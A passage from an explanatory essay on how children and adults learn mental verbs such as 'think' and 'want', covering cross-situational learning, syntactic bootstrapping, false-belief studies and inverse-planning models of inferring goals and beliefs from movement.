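To test this, they had 15 students click on one of five pictures each time they heard a made-up word. The right kind of object appeared all five times a word was heard, and no wrong kind appeared more than twice. Average scores rose over the five trials, as the statistical account predicts. But students who had just clicked on the wrong picture for a word were right the next time only 20% of the time, the same as random clicking. If "zud" meant bear and a student had clicked on a door, having seen a bear that time didn't help the student pick the bear the next time. Students' eye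 movements showed no sign that they remembered the bear either. Two further experiments, in which some trials had only two pictures, led the researchers to the same conclusion.

The steady rise in the average doesn't contradict this. Gleitman and Trueswell point out that if each person learns a word suddenly but at a different moment, the group's average will climb gradually. Yu and Smith, who said they couldn't identify the mechanism, tested people only at the end, so the scores could have come from either kind of learner.

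Some evidence suggests that people remember more than one guess when the task is easy enough. Smith, Smith and Blythe (2011), in *Cross-Situational Learning*, found that people rigorously eliminated wrong meanings when there was little uncertainty. When uncertainty was higher, or when different words were mixed together, they relied on a rougher method based on frequency. Trueswell and colleagues reply that this study did not check whether a learner with a single guess would fit the data.

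A learner who forgets every rejected guess also can't learn both meanings of a word like "trunk" (an elephant's nose and a suitcase), because each example of one meaning would make them discard the other. Gleitman and Trueswell therefore favour a revised model, called Pursuit, which still makes one guess at a time but can return to guesses it has rejected. It learned words from recordings of speech to children at least as well as a model that tracked everything. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much people store, which probably depends on how hard the task is.

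For verbs, it may not matter much whether learners keep a single guess or track statistics across scenes. Medina and colleagues argue that learners avoid drifting towards vague meanings because they don't compare stored scenes, and note that children's early words are very concrete. But a learner who keeps a single guess and happens to start with "look" would have little reason to give it up, since almost every later scene will fit it. A learner who tracks statistics can notice that people look at things whatever word the mother says, but will still find little in the scenes that points to "think".

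### Too few examples, or the wrong kind?

Suppose that people look slightly more thoughtful when the word is "think" than when it is "put", so that a typical scene multiplies the odds of "think" over "put" by 1.1. Six independent scenes multiply the odds by less than 2, which hardly helps anyone choosing among dozens of verbs. A hundred multiply them by nearly 14,000. Someone who fails after six such scenes needs more of them, but more scenes won't help if the factor is exactly 1.

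For most of the nouns, more examples of the same kind clearly help, especially unambiguous ones. For many verbs, people seem to interpret the scenes in a way that favours a wrong word, so the factor is effectively below 1 and more examples could do harm. Comparing scenes more carefully might change this, since part of the problem is how people use the evidence.

It is harder to say which problem "think" has. Nobody guessed it from six examples, but that would also be likely if the factor were 1.1. None of these experiments with real scenes used more than six examples per word, so they can't rule out a faint signal that a child could pick up over thousands of examples. Researchers could test for one by measuring how often signs of thought accompany "think" compared with other verbs, across a much larger set of recordings.

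Watching more scenes doesn't help a child tell "chase" from "flee", because every scene that fits one word also fits the other. The child needs other evidence, such as the rest of the sentence.

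## How do learners work out words such as "think" and "want"?

The same scene can show both chasing and fleeing, but the sentence used to describe it can tell a learner which one a new verb means. Suppose a rabbit is chasing an elephant. If someone says "The rabbit is glorping the elephant", the made-up word "glorp" probably means "chase". If they say "The elephant is glorping the rabbit", it probably means "flee".

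In 1994, Cynthia Fisher and colleagues tested whether sentence structure helps people interpret a new verb. They used puppets to act out scenes, such as a rabbit chasing an elephant, for adults and for children aged three and four. When the speaker only said "Oh look, glorping!", both groups tended to think the word meant something like "chase". This tendency was stronger when the sentence put the rabbit first. When it put the elephant first, they tended to switch to "run away", though the children did so less reliably than the adults. The results cover several such pairs of verbs, including "give" and "get".

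Where speakers look can also reveal their point of view. Rebecca Nappa and colleagues showed adults a picture of a dog chasing a man and asked them to guess what a character called John was saying about it. The adults were more likely to guess "run away" or "flee" when John was looking at the man. This evidence was preliminary and came only from adults.

In syntactic bootstrapping, children use what they already know about sentence structure as evidence about what a new word means. This should help most with verbs like "think", because watching people helps so little in learning them.

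### The same verbs with six kinds of evidence

Gillette and colleagues measured how much sentences can help. They filmed eight mothers playing with toddlers of about 21 months and picked the 24 verbs that the mothers said most often. They then took every use of these verbs by three of the mothers, 349 in all, ranging from 4 for "pull" to 84 for "go". They divided 120 students into six groups and gave each group different information about those uses. The students looked at all their evidence for a verb before making a single guess.

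| What the students had | Verbs they guessed |
|---|---|
| Silent video clips | 7.7% |
| Lists of the nouns in each sentence | 16.5% |
| Clips and noun lists | 29% |
| Sentences with nonsense nouns and verbs | 51.7% |
| Sentences with only the verb missing | 75% |
| Sentences with only the verb missing, and clips | 90.4% |

The nouns were listed alphabetically, so the students couldn't learn anything from their order. The lists still helped a little, because some nouns go with only a few verbs. If a mother's sentence contained "phone", for example, the verb might well be "call", "talk" or "listen". The rise from 7.7% to 16.5% could be due to chance, but students who had both the clips and the nouns did reliably better than students who had only one.

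The fourth group saw no clips, only sentences in which every noun and verb had been replaced with a nonsense word. The researchers kept the word order, the endings and small words such as "that". In an invented example, "Daddy thinks that the dog is sleeping" would become something like "Blick GORPS that the dax is zupping". The students correctly guessed more than half the verbs from sentences like these.

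Restoring the real nouns to their places in the sentences raised the score to 75%. A noun's position matters because a food word near an unknown verb doesn't show that the verb means "eat", since the mother may be saying that candy will ruin the child's appetite. Adding the clips raised the score to 90.4%, but this increase was not statistically reliable, perhaps because the students were already close to the maximum.

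From structure alone, the students correctly guessed the six verbs that the researchers classed as mental ("see", "look", "want", "know", "like" and "think") 90% of the time, and all the other verbs only 40% of the time. With silent video, the mental verbs had been harder to guess than the others.

The students already knew English, which probably helped them most with the mental verbs. Only a few of the verbs mothers often say can come before "that" and a clause, so a student could choose from "think", "know", "see" and "say". A toddler has no such list and has to work out a meaning from the sentence structure. The 90% shows that sentences contain strong clues to these verbs, but we need experiments with children to find out whether they can use them.

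### What a clause can reveal

The structure of a sentence gives clues to what its verb means, because it depends partly on that meaning. Snoring involves one participant, throwing involves two, and giving involves three, so people say "Joe snored", "Joe threw the ball" and "Joe gave Bill the ball". Thinking involves a person and something that may or may not be true, which takes a whole clause to express, as in "Ann thinks that the park is closed". A clause like this, which gives the content of a thought or statement, is called a sentence complement. You can see, know or say that the cheese is in the refrigerator, but you can't "go that the cheese is in the refrigerator".

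Such clues are not perfect. Swanson and Lidz (2026) give the example of stealing in their review of this research, *Syntactic Bootstrapping*. Stealing involves a thief, a victim and something stolen, but people often mention only two of them, as in "She stole the box".

A "that" clause narrows a verb's possible meanings mostly to thinking, saying and perceiving. To separate "think" from "want", a learner can check whether the clause after the verb has a tense. English speakers say "John thinks that Mary is home" but "John wants Mary to be home". "Mary is home" has a tense and could stand alone as a statement, but "Mary to be home" could not. Learners can still use this clue when people leave out "that", as they often do in sentences like "I think it's a dog".

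Children can't be born knowing to look for tense, because languages mark the difference between "think" and "want" in different ways. In French, the clauses after both verbs have a tense, but the verb after "want" takes a special form, the subjunctive. In German, only the clause after "think" can have the word order of an ordinary statement.

The linguists Valentine Hacquard and Jeffrey Lidz propose that in all these languages, clauses after verbs of belief nevertheless look like ordinary statements. They connect this with how people use the verbs. "I think she's at school" is often a way of saying that she is at school, whereas "I want you to go to your room" is a way of telling someone to go there. A child who expected clauses after verbs of belief to look like statements could find the right clue in any of these languages. Swanson and Lidz report that computer models using this kind of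 strategy separated belief verbs from desire verbs in both English and Mandarin.

A clause without a tense is weaker evidence about a verb's meaning. It often follows "want", but it can also follow "make" ("She made him leave") and "believe" ("I believe her to be honest").

Sentence structure also can't distinguish verbs that differ only in the event they describe. A cook can freeze a fish or burn it, and as Gillette and colleagues point out, there is no "hot syntax" to show which. A learner has to see the fish or hear more about it. Some mental verbs differ in finer details of sentence structure. For example, you can "wonder whether" someone will come back, but you can't "expect whether" they will. Others, such as "think" and "believe", appear in much the same sentences.

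How much language helps learners with mental verbs may depend on whether the verbs appear with a clause. *The Role of the Visual Versus Verbal Modality in Learning Novel Verbs* compares teaching verbs through words with teaching them through pictures in a school setting. Words worked better than pictures for action verbs but not for mental verbs. The paper suggests that this result may differ from earlier findings because its mental verbs came in phrases without a clause, such as "dream about a book".

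Steven Pinker raised a deeper objection, that syntactic bootstrapping seems circular because children need to understand sentences to learn the words in them. Gillette and colleagues reply that children can learn a few nouns by watching, and then use them to work out how sentences are built. A child who knows "boy" and "ball", and hears "The boy hit the ball" while a boy hits a ball, can learn that in English the one who acts comes first.

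Gillette and colleagues cite evidence that children at 17 months already look at different pictures depending on whether they hear that Big Bird is tickling Cookie Monster or that Cookie Monster is tickling Big Bird.

### Do children use these clues?

Toddlers use sentence structure to interpret verbs for actions. Swanson and Lidz describe an experiment by Letitia Naigles in which 25-month-olds watched a duck pushing a bunny while both animals moved their arms in circles. Some heard "The duck is gorping the bunny" and others heard "The duck and the bunny are gorping". The children then saw the two actions in separate videos and were asked to find "gorping". Those who had heard the first sentence looked more at the pushing, and the others looked more at the arm movements.

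The best test for mental verbs comes from *When we think about thinking* (Papafragou, Cassidy and Gleitman, 2006), in which adults and four-year-olds watched filmed stories with a narrator. In one, based on Little Red Riding Hood, a boy called Matt brings food to a big cat disguised as his grandmother, so he has a false belief about who he is feeding. In another version, the cat goes with Matt as he brings food to his real grandmother, and his belief is true.

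At the end of each version, the cat described what had happened, using a made-up verb. Sometimes it said "Matt gorps that his grandmother is under the covers", and sometimes "Matt gorps a basket of food". The viewers had to say what "gorp" meant.

Viewers suggested belief verbs, such as "think", more often after stories with a false belief than after stories with a true one. Children did so 27% of the time after false-belief stories and 7% after true-belief stories, and adults 46% and 24%. The sentence mattered even more, at least for adults. When "gorp" came with a "that" clause, children suggested belief verbs 27% of the time and adults 66%. When it came with "a basket of food", people hardly ever did. Belief verbs were most common when a false-belief story was paired with a "that" clause, making up 41% of children's answers and 85% of adults'.

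We can estimate from these averages that, among people who heard the "that" clause, the false belief raised the share of belief verbs from about 13% to 41% for children and from about 47% to 85% for adults. This assumes that every combination of story and sentence counted equally. The scenes therefore helped people learn a word for believing, once the sentence indicated that the cat was talking about something like belief. Ordinary scenes at home rarely include such an obvious mistake.

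The task was much harder for the four-year-olds, who gave some other kind of answer more than half the time even with both clues. Papafragou and colleagues used the same stories and sentences for both age groups, and the same clues helped both. This fits the idea that children learn from the same evidence as adults, but it doesn't explain why the children did so much worse.

### A frog who hopes for hearts

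Harrigan, Hacquard and Lidz (2019), in *Hope for Syntactic Bootstrapping*, tested whether children's understanding of a verb they have rarely heard depends on the kind of clause that follows it. They chose "hope" because it can take either a "that" clause, as in "hopes that it's a heart", or a "to" clause, as in "hopes to get a heart". In a large collection of recorded conversations with children, "hope" came up 364 times per million utterances, compared with about 10,000 for "think" and about 22,000 for "want".

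The children, all four years old, played a game with a puppet called Froggy, who got a sticker whenever an experimenter pulled a heart out of a box, but not for a star. Most of the hearts were red and most of the stars were yellow. Before each shape came out, Froggy saw only its tip, so he guessed that a red shape was a heart and a yellow one was a star. The children could see the whole shape. A silly puppet called Booboo then made a claim about Froggy, and the children said whether Booboo was right.

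The trials with a red star were the most informative. Froggy wanted a heart and thought he was getting one, so all four claims in the table below were true. A different group of 24 children was tested on each claim.

| Booboo's claim when the shape was a red star | Children's answers that Booboo was right |
|---|---|
| "Froggy wants it to be a heart" | 70% |
| "Froggy hopes to get a heart" | 50% |
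| "Froggy hopes that it's a heart" | 32% |
| "Froggy thinks that it's a heart" | 14% |

With "think", the children mostly answered as if Booboo had simply said that the shape was a heart. With "want", they mostly answered according to what Froggy wanted. Their answers for "hope" fell in between and depended on the clause. They accepted the false claim "Froggy hopes that it's a star" 63% of the time, compared with 29% for "Froggy hopes to get a star".

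One weakness is that the two sentences with "hope" differ in more than the type of clause. "To get a heart" mentions getting something, which may have reminded the children of the stickers. Four-year-olds may also have trouble with any false "that" clause, whatever they think the verb means.

A further experiment makes it more likely that the children were learning something about the verb. In it, 47 children heard both kinds of sentence, one after the other. Those who began with "hopes to" still answered according to Froggy's desires when the sentences changed to "hopes that", whereas those who began with "hopes that" gave mixed answers after the change. In another experiment, the order in which children heard "think" and "want" had no such effect, presumably because they already had firmer ideas about those words.

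### Is "think" late because belief is hard to grasp?

This evidence supports the view that children learn mental verbs late because they need information that scenes don't provide. The main rival view is that they still lack the concepts these verbs express. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff, and Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman, argued in the 1990s that young children do not yet understand that other people's minds can differ from their own.

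The strongest evidence for this view comes from comparing "think" with "want". We can't see wanting any more than we can see thinking, and children hear both words constantly, so a lack of visible evidence should delay both. But children start using "want" to express their desires at about 18 months and understand it by about three, whereas they make mistakes with "think" until at least four. Hundreds of experiments have found that children also struggle with tests of understanding false beliefs until about the same age, as we would expect if they couldn't learn "think" until they had the idea of a belief.

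Three-year-olds make a mistake with "think" that they don't make with "want". If John thinks that Mary is home but she is out, they typically reject the true sentence "John thinks that Mary is home". If John wants Mary to be home and she is out, they correctly accept "John wants Mary to be home". *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* shows that they understand such desire sentences even when the desire also conflicts with their own.

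So three-year-olds understand, at least for desires, that another person's mental state can differ from the facts and from their own. This rules out the broadest version of the conceptual view, but a narrower version, in which children understand desire early and belief late, fits the results well.

Harrigan and colleagues describe an experiment by Lewis, Hacquard and Lidz that is harder to reconcile with the narrower version. In the experiment, Dora is looking for Swiper and thinks he is behind a toy box, but he is behind a curtain. Three-year-olds reject "Dora thinks that Swiper is behind the toy box", as usual. A child who couldn't imagine a false belief would have to assume that Dora thinks Swiper is where he really is, and would accept "Dora thinks that Swiper is behind the curtain". The three-year-olds rejected this sentence too.

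The researchers concluded that three-year-olds know what "think" means but misjudge why a speaker uses it. The children take "Dora thinks that Swiper is behind the toy box" as an indirect claim that he is there, so they reject the sentence when he isn't.

Adults use "think" both to make cautious claims and to describe someone's state of mind. If someone asks who stole a cupcake, "John thinks Bill was the thief" is a cautious way of accusing Bill. If someone asks why John is angry with Bill, the same sentence describes John's state of mind. De Marneffe and Elsner (2015), who give this example in *I think that's enough*, found that adults speaking to children rarely use mental verbs to report beliefs.

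### What children hear when adults say "think"

Van Elswyk's *Veridicality and the acquisition of think* offers a different explanation of the same mistakes, which is that children first take "think" to work like "prove" or "show". Nobody can prove that Swiper is behind the toy box if he isn't there, so children reject the sentence about the toy box. They would also reject the sentence about the curtain, because Dora doesn't know he is there. We therefore can't tell from the Dora experiment whether three-year-olds have the adult meaning of "think" or this stricter one.

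Ordinary conversation would do little to correct such a mistake. Van Elswyk cites a study of recorded speech to children in which 67% of uses of "think" had "I" or "we" as the subject, 91% were in the present tense and 89% were not negated. People who say "I think it's a dog" usually believe it and are usually right, so children seldom hear "think" used for a belief that turns out to be false.

Children's own early uses of "think" may not be about thoughts either. Brandt et al. (2016) describe research in which children of about three used many mental verbs only about themselves, as in "I think it's in there". *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* discusses the suggestion that "I think" is at first a fixed phrase meaning something like "maybe". Children start to talk about what other people think at around 3 or 3½, and do so less often than they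 say "I think".

"Think" might be harder to learn than "want", even for a child who understands both ideas. Sentence structure can show the child that "think" belongs with verbs of belief, but to learn that a belief may be false, the child needs to hear the word in situations that show this, and these seem to be rare. "Want" is less of a problem because people often say it when they don't yet have what they want.

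### Can language teach the idea of belief?

The psychologist Jill de Villiers and colleagues have proposed that language also influences concepts. In their view, children learn that a true sentence can contain a false clause, as in "Ann thinks that the park is closed" when the park is open, and this gives them a way to represent false beliefs.

Young children have trouble with false clauses even when they don't have to work out what someone believes. In one experiment, children heard about a woman who said she had found her slipper, when it was really a mouse. When asked what the woman said she had found, three-year-olds consistently answered "mouse", although they had just heard the right answer. Some of their mistakes with "think" may therefore come from difficulty with the sentence rather than with reading minds.

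*Worse Theory of Mind in Only-Children Compared to Children With Siblings* describes a study that followed children aged three to four for 13 months and found that those whose parents talked more about mental states later did better on false-belief tests. A second study, of 224 children over a year, also found that parents' talk about mental states predicted children's understanding of other minds. But parents may talk more about thoughts to children who already understand other minds, and some families may differ in other ways that increase both the talk and the understanding.

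If de Villiers is right, a child could use "that" clauses to work out roughly what kind of word "think" is, and then use sentences with "think" to develop a fuller idea of belief. It would then be misleading to ask whether the concept or the information comes first.

### Do infants already understand false beliefs?

The conceptual view would be hard to defend if infants understood beliefs long before they could talk, and several experiments since 2005 seemed to show that they do. In some, infants as young as seven months appeared surprised when a person's actions didn't fit that person's beliefs, even when the beliefs were false. Swanson and Lidz cite these studies as evidence that children's main difficulty is matching the word to an idea they already have.

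Van Elswyk points out that many other laboratories have failed to replicate the original studies of false belief in infants and toddlers. There is better evidence that children aged 18 to 24 months can keep track of what other people know and don't know. Older children in the United States, Australia, China, Iran and Turkey also passed tests about knowledge before tests about false belief. Van Elswyk cautions that better methods might still show that infants understand false beliefs.

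For now, the infant studies give only weak support to the idea that children have a full concept of belief before they learn "think". The failed replications don't show that infants lack the concept, and they don't affect the other evidence that children need sentences to learn mental verbs.

The two views may explain different parts of the delay. A shortage of visible evidence explains why "want" and "think" are both hard to learn by watching, but not why "think" takes longer. That could be because children understand false belief later, because of how adults use the word, or both. A two-year-old who could tell what other people know, but not what they mistakenly believe, might still notice that "think" comes with the same sort of clause as "know" and "say". To such a child, "Daddy thinks the dog is outside" could mean much the same as "Daddy knows the dog is outside", and the difference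 would show only when Daddy was wrong.

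## How well do people and AI models read goals and beliefs from actions?

People who watch a silent film of moving triangles talk freely about wishes and fears, even though nobody guessed "think" from the silent videos of mothers and toddlers. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made such a film by moving cardboard shapes a little at a time. For about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. The researchers showed the film twice to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened.

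Only one student described the film almost entirely as geometry, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The others saw living things, nearly always people, though two students saw birds. In one typical account, a man has planned to meet a girl, but she turns up with another man. The two men fight, and the girl goes into a room to get out of the way. The first man follows her in, though she "apparently does not want to be with" him. After the couple escape, he breaks down the walls in a rage.

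Heider and Simmel told 36 other students to treat the shapes as people, then asked about them. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or used a similar word, and 33 said the disc had gone into the house for protection or because it was afraid. They agreed less about causes. Half thought the triangles were men fighting over a woman, while 11 thought the large triangle was simply a bully. A last group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw people, but their stories varied far more, and one student wrote about Man, Woman, Evil and Fate.

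How far viewers agree depends on what the shapes do. The disc enters the house while the triangles are fighting, so hiding is the obvious explanation. Agreement also depends on the viewer. Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2022) describes a study in which people did not always agree on which information was social. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features influence how people perceive social behaviour, and that this influence is stable for each person but differs between people.

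People who watched the triangles had an easier task than people who watched the mothers, who had to guess the exact word a speaker had chosen. Viewers of the triangles could explain the film in any words, so "frightened", "shy" and "hiding" would all be acceptable descriptions of the disc.

Heider and Simmel's film shows how readily people explain movement by mental states. They weren't testing whether the answers were correct, and couldn't have done so, because a triangle has no wishes. The film doesn't show how people infer mental states from movement.

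### Working backwards from a path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer someone's goal by asking, in effect, which goal would have led a sensible planner to move that way. Psychologists call this inverse planning because the observer reasons backwards from the route to the goal.

Suppose Ann leaves her office for either the library or the bakery, which are both beyond a long wall with a gate. The library is 10 minutes away if she walks round the end of the wall and 11 through the gate. The bakery is 12 minutes away round the end and 10 through the gate. She walks round the end.

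The observer starts by giving each of her two possible destinations, the library and the bakery, a 50% chance. The observer then works out how she would probably walk to each one, assuming that she prefers shorter routes but doesn't always take them. If each minute of walking lowers a route's utility by 1 and β is 1, the softmax rule gives a 73% chance that she goes round the end if she wants the library and a 12% chance if she wants the bakery. She did go round the end, which is about six times as probable if she wants the library, so by Bayes' rule the chance that she wants the library rises from 50% to 86%.

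What she could have done instead matters as much as the direction of her first steps. If someone had locked the gate, she would have had to go round the end wherever she was going, and the observer would have learned nothing from her first steps.

### Guessing where an alien is going

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason like this. They showed 16 people 99 animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, and told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each place was to be the goal.

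Viewers took account of the routes the alien had passed up. In some mazes, the wall had a gap that led almost straight to B. When the alien went round this wall, viewers thought B was a less likely goal than when it went round a solid one. Later, when the alien's latest steps fitted A and B equally well, viewers still rated A nearly twice as likely, because an alien going to B should have used the gap.

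The researchers compared the viewers' average ratings with the predictions of four computer models. Three were inverse planners that differed in how they represented goals. In the first, the alien had a single fixed goal. In the second, its goal could change along the way, and in the third, it could make a stop before its final goal. The fourth model did no planning and predicted that the alien was heading for whatever it had last moved towards.

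In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the alien's whole path, then judged which goal it had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make one or more complete trips, then predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the viewers' answers, where 1 means that they rose and fell together exactly and 0 means no relation.

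| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-movement rule did almost as well as the best planner in the first experiment. An alien that wants to reach A is usually moving towards A, so a viewer can often infer its goal without thinking about planning. The rule failed mainly on the mazes with a gap, where earlier steps mattered.

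The third experiment distinguishes the models better, because the last movement doesn't help much in predicting a new trip. People assumed the alien had a stop to make on the way, at least when it kept passing through the same spot for no other apparent reason. Baker and colleagues point out that an observer could explain any path by adding enough stops. If someone wanders slightly on the way home, we don't usually conclude that each wobble had a purpose. We do infer a purpose from a long detour past the market, and more confidently if the person makes it whether they start from work or from the doctor's. The model gives similar results because it starts with a lower probability for complicated goals, so inferring them takes more evidence.

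No single model did best in all three experiments. The researchers tuned each model to the viewers' answers, then scored it on animations they had not used for tuning, to avoid giving flexible models an unfair advantage. The results are good evidence that people weigh routes against each other, but weaker evidence about which goals people consider, since that seems to change with the task.

### The student and the food trucks

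The alien always knew the whole maze, so it could not be wrong about it. People are often wrong about their surroundings, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to beliefs.

In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks sometimes come to campus, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, pauses, and goes back to the Korean one.

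Most observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though it appears nowhere in the scene. This inference depends on several assumptions. Walking is a nuisance, so he must have hoped to find something better than Korean food at the far spot. He could not see that spot from his office, so he could have been wrong about what was there. He changed his mind when he saw the Lebanese truck, so it was not what he was after.

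The model makes the same assumptions explicit. It calculates what the student can see from each place, how that changes his beliefs, and what he would do depending on how much he wanted each kind of food. It tests many combinations of beliefs and desires, and gives more weight to those that make his actual walk probable.

Sixteen people watched 73 animations of this kind and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot. The model's inferences correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Comparing the model with three simpler ones shows which of its assumptions matter.

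| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that assumes the student always knows where the trucks are can't explain why he walked round the building, because he would already have known that the Mexican truck wasn't there. It therefore fails completely at inferring his beliefs and is also worse at inferring his desires, a bit like an observer who doesn't know that people can be mistaken.

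The results for beliefs don't clearly favour the full model, because a rule that used only the direction of movement, with weights the researchers fitted to people's answers, did as well. The rule's predictions fell into two clusters, so it captured the broad pattern but missed the finer differences. Still, on this evidence alone, people might judge beliefs by a rough rule, such as "he went to look, so he thought it was there".

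The 0.91 for desires also comes from less evidence than the 73 animations suggest, because they fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. People's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type, and the model could not predict the small differences, so the 0.91 reflects getting seven patterns right. Ratings of belief did vary within types, with the layout of the walls and the length of the walk, and the model predicted some of that variation.

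A second experiment gives stronger evidence that people reason about planning. The researchers told 176 people which of three food carts a walker liked best, and the viewers had to work out where the carts were from the walker's path. For example, if the walker looks into one hall, moves on to another and then returns to the first, the cart in the first is probably the second favourite, and the favourite was probably in the other hall but closed. The full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a rule based on movement.

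The observer has an easier task in these experiments than with Ann's lunches. Her visits to the café fitted a preference for it and a false belief about the park equally well, because she never went to look at the park. The student did go to look, and his turning back lets an observer distinguish what he wanted from what he believed. When he went straight to the Korean truck, neither people nor the model could infer much about which of the other two he preferred. An observer can learn about beliefs from actions mainly when the person does something that only makes sense given a particular belief.

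### What ten-month-olds expect

Infants also seem to judge how much someone wants something by how much effort they will make to get it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 ten-month-olds cartoons of a round character that could jump over a barrier to reach one of two others. It jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach the first character, and jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one to reach the second. It approached both equally often, so only the effort differed.

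An adult can see that the character values the second companion more, because it made a medium effort for the second but refused to make the same effort for the first. To test whether infants had inferred this, the researchers put the character on level ground between the two companions and had it approach one of them. The infants looked for 27.0 seconds on average when it chose the companion it had worked less for, and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other. Psychologists usually interpret longer looking as a sign of surprise.

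The experiment had three versions, with 24, 24 and 32 infants. The first used barriers, which require higher jumps, so infants might have been paying attention to height or distance, with no notion of effort. The second version therefore used ramps of different steepness, and the third used gaps of different widths, which the character crossed with jumps of equal height. The difference appeared on average in all three versions, but individual infants varied a lot.

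Liu and colleagues don't know whether infants think of effort as something a character feels or as a physical quantity, like the force needed to lift a weight. They also tested only one kind of goal, and didn't test drawbacks that can't be seen, such as risk or mental effort.

Children start using "want" at about 18 months, so this result fits the view that they understand wanting before they have a word for it. That link is an inference, because Liu and colleagues didn't test words. The result also applies only to desire, because the character could see everything that mattered and the infants had no need to consider what it believed.

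### Are people's judgements correct?

A correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements means that the model predicts what people will say about the student. We can't check whether those judgements are right, because the student was an animated character with no real goals or beliefs. The researchers also left out five animations in which nobody could make sense of the path as rational behaviour.

In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues suggest that judgements like these are probably accurate when someone is walking towards food, because people plan short walks quite well. They also warn that we may expect people to act just as sensibly in situations where they don't, which could explain why experiments on irrational choices surprise us so much. An observer who expects everyone to act efficiently would misread a daily smoker who wants to quit.

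To measure accuracy, researchers need real behaviour and a known answer, but it is hard to establish what someone was thinking or feeling. Tests that ask people to name the emotion in a photograph have often used actors and counted whatever most viewers said as correct. Researchers can instead ask the person in the photograph, but people can misreport what they felt.

Pillai, Sheppard and Mitchell (2012), in *Can People Guess What Happened to Others from Their Reactions?*, avoided the problem by asking about events. They invited 40 people to be filmed posing facial expressions, and started filming before telling them. The researcher then did one of four things with each person: told a weak joke, kept the person waiting while she made a phone call, told a story about her terrible day, or gave a string of compliments.

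The researchers cut the reactions into silent clips of about four to nine seconds. Another 35 people first watched the researcher act out all four events, then watched the clips and said which event the person in each clip was reacting to. They were right 90% of the time about the waiting, 57% about the story, 51% about the compliments and 45% about the joke. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

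The waiting was easiest to recognise because people yawned, sighed and looked around the room. The other three events often made people laugh. Viewers could presumably see the laughter, but it was weak evidence for any one of those events, for the same reason that a thoughtful look is weak evidence that a mother said "think".

These scores may overstate the viewers' ability. The person who edited the clips knew which event each came from and picked the most expressive moments. Choosing from four events is also much easier than working out, with no list, what has just happened to a stranger. But the viewers knew nothing about the people in the clips, and a friend might have done better. The test measures whether people can infer the cause of a reaction, as Pillai and colleagues intended, so someone could pass without knowing exactly what the person felt.

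### Small worlds and short lists

In all of these experiments except Heider and Simmel's, the observer had only a few possible goals to consider. The aliens had three places to go, the student had three trucks and the infants' character had two companions. In the planning experiments, the researchers also told the adults that the dot was an intelligent creature or explained what the student could see. In everyday life, observers have to think of the possible explanations themselves, and they can't choose the right one if they haven't thought of it, however good the evidence. If a woman stops in the street, turns and runs the other way, she may have changed her mind, or posted a letter and set off on her next errand, or remembered something.

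*Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) argues that much of people's understanding of each other, which psychologists call theory of mind, can be described as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). On this account, an observer has a rough model of how people turn beliefs and desires into actions. The observer can use this model to predict what someone will do, or work backwards from what they did to infer their beliefs and desires, which is the same kind of problem as IRL.

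Jara-Ettinger gives the example of waiting for a friend in a coffee shop. She hasn't come, and you suspect she lost track of time, as she often does. Then you remember that the shop has a second branch next to her office, and realise she is probably waiting for you there. You kept looking for other explanations even though the first was good enough. Current models can weigh explanations they are given, but are much worse at thinking of new ones.

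The models also represent beliefs unnaturally, as complete descriptions of everything relevant that a person might think about the world. If we see Sally sip from a coffee cup and spit out old wine, we conclude that she didn't know the wine was there, without considering whether she knows she is standing up. Jara-Ettinger suggests that people assume others share roughly their own beliefs, then look for exceptions. If so, someone's beliefs should be harder to infer when they differ from the observer's in many ways at once. None of the planning experiments tested this.

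Desires are also more complicated than a score for each place. Someone may like coffee with sugar but neither by itself, or want coffee only after eating. The same trip to a café may be for the coffee, to see a friend, or both, and the actions alone don't show how many reasons there were. A planner that gives the café a single score will predict the next visit, but not what the person will do when the friend is away.

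Researchers have loosened some of these limits. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to characters who help or obstruct each other. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* covers cases where the observer sees no behaviour at all, such as inferring from a chewed-up pencil that somebody was anxious. Its model reconstructs what the person probably did and infers their mental state from that, and it matched people's judgements better than a simple cue-based rule. The food-truck study leaves open whether any of this extends to adults' more complex thoughts, such as what Harold believes about how beautiful Julie wants him to think she is.

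### Seeing, inferring and guessing

The planning models are AI programs of a kind, and in their small worlds they come close to the average person. But their programmers gave them the map, the possible goals, the penalty for each step and the area visible from every square. The models also started from a list of the student's positions, while people had to work out the student's movements from an animation.

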